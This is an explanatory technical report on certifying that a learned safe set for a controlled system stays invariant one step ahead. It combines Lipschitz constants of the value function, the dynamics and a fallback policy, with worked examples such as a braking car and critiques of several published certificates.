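# Certifying that a learned safe set stays safe one step ahead, using Lipschitz bounds on value, dynamics and fallback policy

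## What does it mean to certify a safe set one step ahead?

In control engineering, a safety certificate is a proof that a controlled system, such as a drone, will avoid failure for as long as it runs. The proof usually relies on a set of states that contains no failures and that the controller can always keep the system inside. A system that starts in such a set stays safe. Engineers can work out the set by hand for simple machines, but for complicated ones they increasingly train a neural network to mark the safe states. Training doesn't prove that the marks are right. One-step certification can supply that proof afterward by checking that, from every marked state, the system's next state is also marked.

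### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. Its *state* x consists of its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses an *input* u, which is the acceleration it commands. The brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s². The *dynamics* f(x, u) give the next state from the present state and the input. For example, one step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s and the distance by 0.1v − 0.025 metres.

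A *policy* π assigns an input to every state. The *fallback policy* is the controller that must be able to keep the system safe when it takes over. For the car, it is full braking until standstill. Substituting the fallback policy into the dynamics gives the *closed-loop map* F(x) = f(x, π(x)), which is the next state when that policy acts.

The car can be unsafe before it touches the wall. At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop, so with 9 metres left no controller can prevent a crash. A *safety value* V accounts for this. It is a function of the state, and its sign determines whether the state is marked safe. For the car a good choice is V = d − v²/10, the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s, V is 2 with 12 metres to go and −1 with 9. The *safe set* S consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026)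 computes the safe set of a race-car model with five state variables. That set also depends on speed, shrinking inward from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

In this report, V(x) ≥ 0 means that the state x is marked safe. Much of the field uses the opposite sign convention. For example, in the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), a positive value means that the system will fail. Results from such works appear here with their signs converted.

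### Why one step is enough

The safe set S has *one-step invariance* under the fallback policy if F maps every state in S to a state in S. In terms of the value, this means that V(F(x)) ≥ 0 whenever V(x) ≥ 0.

The car passes because full braking keeps V constant. From 12 metres and 10 m/s, one step of full braking leads to 11.025 metres and 9.5 m/s. The stopping distance from 9.5 m/s is 9.025 metres, so V is still 2. The same happens from any other state, because under full braking the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the car travels. A state with V ≥ 0 therefore cannot turn into one with V < 0.

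The guarantee for all time follows from one-step invariance by induction. Suppose the system starts at a state x₀ in S. One-step invariance puts x₁ = F(x₀) in S, and applying it again puts x₂ = F(x₁) in S. In general, if the state after k steps is in S, so is the state after k + 1 steps. This shows that the system never leaves S, without simulating a long trajectory. If S also contains no failure states, which is a condition on V alone, the system never fails.

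In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call these two conditions forward invariance and constraint satisfaction, and present them as both necessary and sufficient for a set of states to be safe for all time. A certificate only needs them to be sufficient. They are necessary for the largest safe set of a policy, but not for every set of safe states. For example, the car is safe starting at 12 metres and 10 m/s, but a set containing only that state fails the one-step test because the car leaves it on its first step.

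The definition concerns a particular policy. A weaker property, control invariance, requires only that at each state in S *some* input leads back into S. This shows that a safe controller exists, but a machine needs a specific controller to run. The fallback policy need not handle routine control. Wang and colleagues describe a common arrangement, the safety filter, in which an ordinary task controller proposes an input and the filter predicts the next state. If that state is in S, the filter lets the input through; otherwise the fallback policy acts. If the prediction is accurate, both branches end in S, so the induction still holds.

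### Where safety values come from, and why they need checking

For the car, V came from a schoolbook formula. In general, V comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of optimal control. It starts from a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. V(x) is the smallest l that the system meets along its path when controlled as well as possible. In *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, this value solves the equation V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }. The value of a state is thus the smaller of its present margin and the best value it can reach in one step. Engineers can solve the equation accurately on a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The five-variable race car of Wang and colleagues needed about 159 million grid points, and Ganai and colleagues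 put the practical limit at six variables. For larger systems, engineers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a network on sampled transitions until the two sides of a closely related equation roughly agree. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) accordingly treats reinforcement learning as a sample-based approximation to the same kind of fixed point.

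Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that a trained network fails to satisfy the equation exactly at most points. The standard training loss penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, so unsafe states marked safe can be as frequent as safe states marked unsafe. They bias training towards underestimates, but note that with finitely many samples any bound on the remaining error is only a probabilistic estimate. Yang and colleagues identify another reason unsafe states are marked safe, which better fitting would not remove. Reinforcement learning usually solves a discounted version of the equation, because the original does not guarantee convergence, and the exact solution of the discounted version marks too many states as safe.

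Wang and colleagues measured these errors for their race car by comparing the learned values with the grid solution. Values learned by reinforcement learning had false-safe rates of 1.45 and 0.22 percent, depending on what the network observed, and two other learning methods had rates of 0.00 percent. These are good results, but a rate that rounds to zero does not prove there are no errors, and the comparison was possible only because five variables still fit on a grid.

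Statistical guarantees are one response. For a more realistic car model with seven variables, the same team ran two-second simulations from a million starting states. The resulting guarantee holds with very high confidence, but it allows up to 1 percent of the certified set to be unsafe. Deterministic certificates, including one-step certification with Lipschitz bounds, allow no exceptions but require more knowledge of the system. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) used deterministic certification for a drone race with twelve state variables, relying on a bound on how sensitive the dynamics are to the state.

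### From finitely many states to all of them

The induction needs one-step invariance at every state in S, but S contains infinitely many states and a computer can evaluate V(F(x)) at only finitely many of them. Suppose that after training, the network's value for the car is d − v²/12, which overstates the strength of the brakes by a fifth. At 5.6 metres and 8 m/s, the learned value is 0.27, and after one step of full braking it is 0.14, so the check passes. At 5.4 metres and the same speed, the value falls from 0.07 to −0.06, so the check fails. Testing only the first state would miss this violation 20 centimetres away. The car needs 6.4 metres to stop from 8 m/s, so it hits the wall from either position. From 5.6 metres, it leaves the marked set on the third step instead of the first. Passing the check at one state therefore does not show that the car is safe from that state.

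A limit on how fast a function can change closes the gap. A function g has *Lipschitz constant* L if ‖g(p) − g(q)‖ ≤ L‖p − q‖ for all points p and q, as defined in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025), so the output changes by at most L per unit change in the input. For example, take the true stopping distance v²/10 for speeds between 0 and 20 m/s. Its slope, v/5, is at most 4 in this range, so L = 4 works. Without a top speed, the slope would grow without limit and no constant would work. With L = 4, a speed change of 0.5 m/s alters the stopping distance by at most 2 metres, but between 10 and 10.5 m/s the actual change is only 1.025 metres. The constant has to cover the steepest point in the range, which here is the top speed, so it overstates the change everywhere else.

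For the optimistic network at 8 m/s, the value after one step of braking changes by exactly one metre for each metre of distance, so its Lipschitz constant in that direction is 1. The check at 5.6 metres gave 0.1375 before rounding, so it covers every distance down to 5.4625 metres at that speed, but not the failure at 5.4 metres. To cover states that differ from the checked one in speed as well as distance, we need the *composition constant*, a bound on how fast V(F(x)) changes with x that combines the Lipschitz constants of the value, the dynamics and the fallback policy.

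The certificate also depends on how far an unchecked state can be from a checked one. The *covering radius* ε of a finite set of checked states is the largest distance from any state in S to its nearest checked state. Every state in S therefore lies within ε of a checked state, and a Lipschitz bound can extend the result of that check to it. When a state mixes metres with metres per second, measuring distance requires a choice of units or weights. Any choice works as long as the Lipschitz constants use the same one.

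Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give a spacing of 2ε/√n for a regular grid in n dimensions. This guarantees a covering radius of at most ε, because the farthest point from a grid cell's centre is a corner. For the car, with distances up to 50 metres, speeds up to 20 m/s and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 50,000 checks, which is manageable. With six state variables, each ranging over 10 units, the same ε requires about 3.5 trillion. The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the same problem that made people turn to neural networks in the first place, so anything that permits a larger ε helps a great deal.

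The covering radius is harder to find when the data are states the system happened to visit instead of points on a grid. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) certifies a learned controller that should keep eight zones of a simulated building between 20 and 26 °C. It takes as covering radius the largest distance from any data point to its nearest neighbour in the data, and states that every state then lies within that radius of the data. In general this is false. Four points on a line at 0, 0.1, 9.9 and 10 each have a neighbour at distance 0.1, but the state at 5 is 4.9 from the nearest of them. Data from a running controller tends to cluster in a similar way, because a working controller keeps returning to the same conditions. The paper reports a certified safety margin of 2.003 °C, yet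 the same policy left the comfort band in 15.4 percent of the time steps of a simulated year. If the band were truly invariant, no zone could leave it once all eight were inside. Some input to the certificate is probably wrong, and the covering radius is an obvious candidate.

### Two gaps between samples

"Between samples" can mean between checked states or between control updates, and a certificate for one does not cover the other. So far it has meant the first. The computer tested the car at 5.6 metres and at 5.8, and the question was what happens from 5.7. But the controller also samples in time, reading the state and picking an input every 0.1 seconds (the *sampling period*). It typically holds that input constant until the next update (a zero-order hold). One-step invariance concerns only the states at the update instants.

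This second gap is harmless for the braking car, because the distance to the wall only falls during a step, so the end of the step is the worst moment. But a car crossing a junction at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between updates, so an obstacle one metre thick can fit between two consecutive positions that both look clear. In the building study, a zone could overheat and recover within one ten-minute time step. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about their own discrete-time definition of safety, and say that sampled systems need separate attention between time steps. Checking more states shrinks the covering radius but does not narrow this gap. Closing it requires a bound on how far the system can move within one sampling period.

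## Why is a bound on the value function alone not enough?

The safety guarantee requires that S contain no failures (l(x) ≥ 0 wherever V(x) ≥ 0) and that the fallback policy map S into itself (V(F(x)) ≥ 0 wherever V(x) ≥ 0). A Lipschitz constant for V limits how much V can differ between nearby states. That is enough to prove the first property, which concerns one state at a time, but not the second, because a state and its successor can lie far apart.

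### What L_V can settle

Suppose we evaluate V on a grid with covering radius ε. Within ε of a grid point xᵢ, V changes by at most L_V ε, so every state there belongs to S if V(xᵢ) ≥ L_V ε, and none does if V(xᵢ) < −L_V ε. The bound leaves the sign of V near xᵢ undetermined only when V(xᵢ) falls between these limits, and a finer grid narrows that range.

Running the second of these tests on the failure states can prove the first property. Suppose the car must stop half a metre short of the wall, so that V = d − 0.5 − v²/10. Up to 20 m/s, V has slope 1 in distance and at most 4 in speed, so L_V = √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12. Every failure state has d < 0 and therefore V < −0.5. With ε = 0.1, V can rise by at most 0.41 between a checked failure state and an unchecked one, so V is negative at every failure state and S contains no failures. Without the half-metre buffer, the test would fail on any practical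 grid, because V is barely negative for a car standing just past the wall.

An even easier way to get the first property is to replace V(x) with the smaller of V(x) and l(x). The new value is negative wherever l is. But this removes states from S, and the successor of a remaining state may be among those removed.

The second property needs something else. A check at xᵢ gives V(F(xᵢ)), and for a nearby state x the Lipschitz bound on V says

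|V(F(x)) − V(F(xᵢ))| ≤ L_V ‖F(x) − F(xᵢ)‖.

The right-hand side contains the distance between the two successors. The covering radius limits the distance between x and xᵢ, but nothing so far limits how far apart F sends them.

### A spike between two checked states

A system with one state variable shows what can go wrong. Let V(x) = 1 − |x|, so that S is the interval from −1 to 1 and L_V = 1. Let l = V, so that the first property holds exactly. The computer checks eleven evenly spaced states from −1 to 1 and finds that the fallback policy moves the system from each of them to 0 in one step. V reaches its maximum of 1 there, so every check returns 1. Every result is ten times L_V ε = 0.1, so the checks would pass even if that margin were required.

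But the same policy may take the system from 0.5, halfway between two checked states, to 1.5. V(1.5) is −0.5, so the system fails on that step.

The map can do this even if it is continuous. For example, F(x) = max{0, 1.5 − 15|x − 0.5|} is 0 except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it rises to 1.5 and falls back with slope 15. This map sends about 3.3 percent of S outside S. Checking states 0.002 apart would detect this spike, but a spike with slope 1,500 would fit between the new checks. For any finite set of checks, some continuous map passes them all and still sends some states outside S.

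The spike can occur even when the dynamics are simple. If f(x, u) = x + u, it comes entirely from the fallback policy, which outputs −0.4 at x = 0.4, +1 at x = 0.5 and −0.6 at x = 0.6. A neural network can represent such a policy, and training only at 0.4 and 0.6 would not penalise the output at 0.5.

A limit on how fast F changes would rule out the spike. If F changed by at most 10 per unit of x, the successor of every state within 0.1 of a checked state would lie within 1 of 0, and so inside S. Li and colleagues proved a Lipschitz constant for their value function under a condition on the dynamics, but their Lipschitz certificate for the drone race still needed the separate bound on the dynamics.

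### Exact solutions can fail too

A value function from reachability analysis takes F into account, unlike the V in the spike example. For a fixed fallback policy, it satisfies V(x) = min{l(x), V(F(x))}. Any function that satisfies this equation at every state has V(x) ≤ l(x), which gives the first property, and V(x) ≤ V(F(x)), which gives the second. The spike example violates the equation at x = 0.5, where the left side is 0.5 and the right side is −0.5.

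The equation can have more than one solution, and learning methods may not find the right one. They start from a guess for V and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the equation. For a state with l = 1 that maps to itself, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}. Every number up to 1 satisfies this, so a guess of −3 never changes.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, got around this with a discounted equation. Writing s for the state and s′ for the next state, it is

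V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum runs over the available inputs and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If two guesses differ by at most δ, their right-hand sides differ by at most γδ, because taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges a difference. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a single solution from any starting guess. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that a run continues after the current step.

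Two states are enough to show why the exact solution marks too many states as safe. Take γ = 0.95 and call the states A and B. A has l = 1, and its only successor is B. B has l = −0.05, and the system never leaves it. Then V(B) = −0.05, and

V(A) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−0.05) = 0.0025.

So A counts as safe, even though the system fails on the next step whatever the controller does. More training would not help, because the equation already holds exactly at both states. Without discounting, V(A) would be −0.05.

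Discounting preserves the first property, because the right-hand side never exceeds l(s). It breaks the second, because it averages the present margin with the future one. With γ = 0.95, a present margin of 1 outweighs a violation of up to about 0.053 at the next step.

Over many steps the error can become much larger. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop. Let l be its distance from the wall, which can be negative because the model lets the car continue past the wall. Putting the full-braking path into the discounted equation gives the following results.

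| γ | Shortest distance marked safe at 10 m/s | Rounds of substitution guaranteed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.1 m | 14 |
| 0.99 | 9.3 m | 69 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 m | 693 |

Raising γ brings the set closer to the true one but slows convergence. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) describes the same conflict and proposes a training method that controls accuracy and convergence with separate parameters. The discounted baseline in that paper raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth et al., 2026) still builds on the discounted form, and it equates the set of states where V ≥ 0 with the policy's safe set only as γ approaches 1.

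Another option is to discount the margins themselves. The value is then the smallest γᵗ l(xₜ) along the path, where t counts the steps. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so A gets −0.0475 and is correctly rejected. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* takes this approach in continuous time, and criticises some earlier formulations for changing what the value means.

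Over an infinite horizon, however, this version gives every safe state a value of exactly 0, because γᵗ l(xₜ) shrinks towards 0 along a path that stays safe for ever. The exact solution has the right sign, but even a tiny training error can flip it, and no check can pass with a positive margin.

Discounting causes less trouble when the system must also reach a target. Li and colleagues discount the margins too, but their values stay positive because a successful path reaches the target in finite time. For these problems, Hsu and colleagues proved that even with the averaging kind of discount, the computed set contains no state from which the system cannot succeed. Interpreting γ as a probability explains the difference. A run that ends before reaching its target counts as a failure, whereas in a pure safety problem a run that ends just before a crash counts as a success.

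### Why a small training error does not help

The *Bellman error* at a state is the difference between the two sides of the equation for V. The training method that Yang and colleagues describe minimises the mean squared Bellman error over randomly sampled states. But invariance depends on the worst state, and the mean gives little information about the error there.

In the spike example, the undiscounted equation holds exactly at all eleven checked states, so the training loss there is zero. Over the whole of S, the mean squared error is about 0.022, while the error at 0.5 is 1. Making the spike ten times narrower cuts the mean to about 0.002 but leaves the error at 0.5 unchanged. So narrowing the spike can make the average error arbitrarily small while S still fails to be invariant.

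More state variables make such failures harder to find. Yang and colleagues report that counterexamples become extremely sparse in high-dimensional spaces. If the violating states occupy a tenth of the range of each of six variables, they make up one millionth of the space, and a million random samples have a 37 percent chance of missing them all.

A bound on the error at every state is much stronger than a bound on the average error, but even a small bound does not prove invariance. If the error in the undiscounted equation is at most δ everywhere, then V(F(x)) ≥ V(x) − δ, so the value may fall by δ on every step. Starting from V = 0.5 with δ = 0.01, this guarantees that V stays non-negative for 50 steps, or five seconds at the car's update rate. For the discounted equation, an error of at most δ everywhere means the network is within δ/(1 − γ) of the exact solution, which is 100δ at γ =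 0.99. The exact solution may itself mark unsafe states as safe.

Invariance requires V(F(x)) ≥ 0 at every state with V(x) ≥ 0, however large V is, so the Bellman error need not be small. For example, multiplying the car's original value, d − v²/10, by 100 gives a Bellman error of 188 at 12 metres and 10 m/s, but the safe set is the same and full braking still keeps the car inside it.

Yang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to verify the equation exactly for a neural network, so they use a verifier to check the two properties directly. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for values that depend on both the state and the input. A certificate built from finitely many checks needs the composition constant instead.

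## How do the three constants combine into one test?

The closed-loop map F combines the dynamics with the fallback policy, so their Lipschitz constants limit how far apart F can send two nearby states. The Lipschitz constant of the value function V then limits how much V can differ between the two next states. These limits give a test that a computer can run on finitely many states.

### From nearby states to nearby values

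Let x be any state in S and xᵢ a checked state at most ε away. The policy's constant L_π limits how much its inputs differ at the two states:

‖π(x) − π(xᵢ)‖ ≤ L_π ε.

The next states can differ for two reasons: the system starts from a different state, and it receives a different input. The dynamics have a constant for each. L_x limits how fast the next state changes with the present state when the input stays the same, and L_u limits how fast it changes with the input when the state stays the same. To use them one at a time, we go through f(xᵢ, π(x)), which is where the system would go from xᵢ if it received the input meant for x. By the triangle inequality,

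‖F(x) − F(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(xᵢ, π(x))‖ + ‖f(xᵢ, π(x)) − f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))‖.

In the first term only the state changes, so the term is at most L_x ε. In the second only the input changes, by at most L_π ε, so the term is at most L_u L_π ε. The next states are therefore at most (L_x + L_u L_π) ε apart, and their values satisfy

|V(F(x)) − V(F(xᵢ))| ≤ L_V (L_x + L_u L_π) ε.

The factor in front of ε is the composition constant. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) derives it the same way for systems with random disturbances, keeping the disturbance fixed while the state and input vary.

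### The test

The test requires

V(F(xᵢ)) ≥ L_V (L_x + L_u L_π) ε

at every checked state xᵢ that has a state of S within distance ε. The right-hand side is the margin.

Passing the test proves one-step invariance. For any state x in S, some checked state xᵢ lies within ε of x by the definition of the covering radius, so the test applies at xᵢ. V(F(xᵢ)) is therefore at least the margin, and V(F(x)) can be lower than V(F(xᵢ)) by at most the margin, so V(F(x)) ≥ 0 and F(x) is in S.

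The argument is a special case of a theorem from *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (Bobiti and Lazar, 2016). The theorem guarantees that a function is at most 0 on a closed and bounded set if, at each sample, the function lies below 0 by at least as much as it could rise within the surrounding cell. The required margin can differ from sample to sample, and it includes an extra term for functions that jump. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* describes combining dense samples with Lipschitz constants as arguably the most popular one-shot way to get deterministic guarantees for functions that mark safe sets.

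The test correctly rejects the spike. With L_V = 1, ε = 0.1 and a result of 1 at every check, F can pass only if its slope is at most 10. The spike has slope 15, which requires a margin of 1.5, but V never exceeds 1. The threshold of 10 is exact because a map that is 0 at two checked states 0.2 apart can rise for only 0.1 before it has to fall again. With slope 10 it just reaches the edge of S, and with any greater slope it can leave. The test also rejects the spike when the margin is computed from the separate constants. The dynamics x + u have L_x = L_u = 1, and the policy falls from +1 to −0.6 over a distance of 0.1, so L_π = 16 and the required margin is 1.7.

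Some of the checked states may have to lie outside S. Suppose S is the interval from −1 to 1 and the grid consists of 0, ±0.6 and ±1.2, with ε = 0.3. The states between 0.9 and 1 are within 0.3 of 1.2 but not of 0.6. Suppose also that the closed-loop map sends every state up to 0.6 to 0.37 and then rises with slope 2.1. With V = 1 − |x|, the value after one step from 0 or ±0.6 is 0.63, exactly the required margin, so those checks pass. But the map sends the state 1 to 1.21, outside S. The check at 1.2 fails because the value after one step is −0.63. If we instead drop the grid points outside S and recompute the covering radius, it rises to 0.4 and the margin to 0.84, so the remaining checks fail.

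If a check fails because xᵢ is in S and V(F(xᵢ)) is negative, then xᵢ is a counterexample and a finer grid won't help. If it fails because V(F(xᵢ)) lies between 0 and the margin, the set may still be invariant, and a smaller ε may prove it. Badings and colleagues use a similar distinction in their verifier, which splits a cell when that might remove the violation and sends the failed states back to training once it has found a counterexample.

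For some safe systems, however, no ε is small enough. Under full braking the car's value stays constant, so a checked state within ε of the boundary of S has a next value of at most L_V ε. The margin is larger than L_V ε because L_x exceeds 1 for the car, so the check fails on every grid. The test can certify a fallback policy only if the policy moves the system inward from the boundary.

### A worked example

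An example is the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state and u is the input. Without input, the state moves 20 percent further from 0 on each step. The fallback policy π(x) = −0.9x moves it back toward 0. With V = 1 − |x|, S is again the interval from −1 to 1.

The constants are L_V = 1, L_x = 1.2, L_u = 1 and L_π = 0.9, so the composition constant is 1 × (1.2 + 1 × 0.9) = 2.1. Checking a state every 0.1 from −1 to 1 gives ε = 0.05 and a margin of 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.105. The closed-loop map is F(x) = 0.3x, so the next value is 1 − 0.3|x|. Its minimum, at the two ends of S, is 0.7, which is well above the margin, so all 21 checks pass.

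The checks pass with enough margin that far fewer would suffice. The smallest next value is 0.7, so the test passes as long as 2.1ε is at most 0.7, which allows ε up to about 0.33. With ε = 1/3, three checks at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 cover S and prove that the system never leaves S.

The policy counteracts the dynamics, so the true slope of F is only 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The composition constant is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, seven times larger, because Lipschitz constants ignore the sign of each effect. With the true slope, a single check at 0 would be enough.

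### Staying in the set or moving inward

The earlier paper *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a closely related test for whether a system stays in a set and also converges to a goal state. The test uses a *Lyapunov function* v, which is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. The set of states with v ≤ c is the safe set of V = c − v, so V rises as v falls.

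Their Theorem 2 requires that at every grid point in the set, one step lowers v by more than

(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v) τ.

Here τ is the covering radius, and L_f is a single constant for the dynamics that covers changes in the state and the input together. The constant here differs from the composition constant in having an extra L_v and in using L_f (L_π + 1) in place of L_x + L_u L_π.

The extra L_v is needed to prove that v decreases. That proof compares v(F(x)) with v(x), and both can change between a grid point and a nearby state. The next value can rise by up to L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ while the present value falls by up to L_v τ, so the margin has to cover both. Invariance compares the next value with 0, which is the same at every state, so its margin only has to cover the change in the next value.

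Mulagaleti and Del Prete treat the two properties as ends of a range. With signs converted, their condition is V(F(x)) ≥ λV(x) for some λ between 0 and 1, and the corresponding constant is the Lipschitz constant of V(F(x)) plus λL_V. At λ = 0 the condition is invariance. At λ = 1 the value may never fall. They recommend λ = 0 when invariance is the only goal, because it needs the fewest samples. (For λ below 1, their bound also allows wider spacing away from the boundary.) In the worked example, the choice of λ has these effects:

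| Property to prove | Constant | Largest ε that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The next value is at least 0 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| The next value is at least half the present value | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| The next value is at least the present value | 3.1 | none |

No ε works in the last row because V is already at its maximum at x = 0 and cannot rise. The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues has the same problem at the goal, where v is already 0. They avoid this by assuming an initial policy known to stabilise the system in a small region around the goal and counting the grid points there as passing.

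Proving decrease shows that the system converges to the goal and that every smaller set of the form v ≤ c is invariant too. A fallback policy that only has to prevent failure needs neither result. For certificates that do require decrease, Badings and colleagues replace the extra L_V term with a lower bound on V over each cell, which they compute by passing the cell's whole range of states through the network. They report that this usually gives a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant. They also check every cell that overlaps the relevant region. Theorem 2 of Berkenkamp and colleagues, as stated, requires checks only at grid points inside the set, which can leave states near its boundary uncovered.

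Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum that falls if it leans too far, because its torque is limited. The learning algorithm started with a model that had too low a mass and no friction. It learned the model's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and the safety test used the worst next value within the Gaussian process's confidence interval. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen.

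The experiment departed from the theory only by fixing the width of the confidence intervals at two standard deviations to speed up learning, because the theoretical intervals were conservative. With this width, the decrease condition holds with high probability at each state separately, but the theorem requires it to hold at all states at once.

### One constant for the dynamics or two

The second difference from Theorem 2 is that the composition constant uses separate constants for the state (L_x) and the input (L_u). Badings and colleagues point out that this never makes the bound worse. Neither L_x nor L_u exceeds L_f, so L_x + L_u L_π is at most L_f (L_π + 1).

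Splitting L_f into L_x and L_u helps only a little in the worked example. If we measure the distance between two state–input pairs by adding the changes in state and input, L_f is 1.2, so the single constant gives L_f (L_π + 1) = 2.28, while the split constants give 2.1. Splitting helps much more when an input has little effect within one step, as with the car. In 0.1 seconds, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration changes the speed by 0.1 m/s and the distance by 0.005 metres. These changes add up to L_u = 0.105, while L_x and L_f are both 1.1. Suppose a policy goes from no braking to full braking over half a metre, so L_π = 10. The single constant then gives 1.1 × 11 = 12.1, and the split constants give 1.1 + 0.105 × 10 = 2.15. Using the single constant would require a grid 5.6 times finer in both distance and speed, or about 32 times as many checks.

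Badings and colleagues used split constants in all the methods they compared, including the baseline, so their experiments do not show how much the split contributes.

Ziadi and colleagues split the constants further in their certificate for the eight-zone building. They give the zone temperatures, the remaining state variables and the outside disturbances a constant and a covering radius each, and add a term for the policy. The temperatures contribute 0.372 °C to the margin, the other state variables 0.277 °C, the policy 0.332 °C and the disturbances 0.016 °C, for a total of 0.997 °C. (They estimated the constants of the dynamics from simulation data.)

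The theorem therefore requires every next temperature in the data to lie at least 0.997 °C inside the comfort band of 20 to 26 °C, or roughly between 21 and 25 °C. The paper's evidence is a simulated year in which the temperatures stay between 20 and 26 °C, which is a weaker condition. The reported safety margin of 2.003 °C does not show that the stricter condition holds, because it is half the width of the band, 3 °C, minus 0.997 °C, and does not depend on how close the temperatures came to the edge. The violations in 15.4 percent of time steps do not contradict the certificate, because they came from the policy before the team retrained it to favour comfort, and the certificate concerns the retrained version.

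### Matching the norms

Lipschitz constants can be multiplied into a valid bound only if they use the same norm on each space they share. Badings and colleagues allow the states and the inputs to have different norms, but every function must use the same norm on the same space. L_π and L_u must therefore use the same norm for changes in the input. L_V, L_x and L_u must use the same norm for changes in the next state, and ε must use the same norm as L_x and L_π for changes in the present state.

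Mixing norms can produce a false certificate. Let V = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. If we measure the change in a state by summing the absolute changes in its coordinates, then L_V = 1. Suppose the dynamics bound instead uses the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and by that measure the next state changes by at most 0.1. The product of the two bounds gives a margin of 0.1. But both coordinates can change by 0.1 at once, which can change V by 0.2. With n state variables, this mistake can make the margin too small by a factor of n.

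The covering radius depends on the norm too. A grid with spacing 0.2 in six variables has a covering radius of 0.1 if distance is the largest coordinate change, about 0.24 if it is the straight-line distance, and 0.6 if it is the sum of the coordinate changes. Badings and colleagues use the sum, so they divide their cell width by the number of variables.

The building certificate shows how easily units can get mixed. Its covering radius is 0.0107 °C for the eight temperatures but only 0.00296 for the full state of 84 variables, which includes those temperatures. Adding variables cannot shorten a distance measured in the same units, so the full state must use a different scale. The policy's term in the margin is correct only if L_π uses that scale too.

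### Where the constants have to hold

The proof compares x with xᵢ, which may lie up to ε outside S, so L_π, L_x and L_u must hold on a slightly enlarged set. Bobiti and Lazar likewise define their functions on the set enlarged by the sampling cells. L_x and L_u must also cover combinations of state and input that never occur in operation, because the derivation uses f(xᵢ, π(x)).

L_V has to hold at the next states, which may be far from xᵢ, and the slope of V near xᵢ does not bound its slope near F(xᵢ). This matters for anyone who uses local constants to reduce the margin, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for their Lyapunov function.

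If we measure L_V on S alone, the test can miss states that leave S. In an extreme case, V is 0.5 everywhere in S and −1 everywhere outside. V is constant on S, so L_V measured there is 0, and so is the margin. Each check then passes if the checked state's next state lies in S, even if states between the checked ones leave S.

This failure depends on the jump at the boundary. If V is continuous, a constant that holds throughout S is enough, even if V is steeper outside. The straight line from F(xᵢ) to F(x) could leave S only if V first fell from the margin to 0 within S, and L_V rules that out over so short a distance. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, but certificates assembled from several pieces may not be. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* constructs V on a limited region and assigns an unsafe value to every state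 beyond it. The check at a marked state then fails if its next state lands outside the region, but V can jump at the region's edge.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar jump. When a new obstacle appears, the method keeps the old certificate in most of the state space and builds a new one around the obstacle. V can jump where the two certificates meet, so the method separately verifies that the system remains safe when it crosses between the two regions. The repairs succeeded on all of the paper's four benchmarks and took tens of seconds on average.

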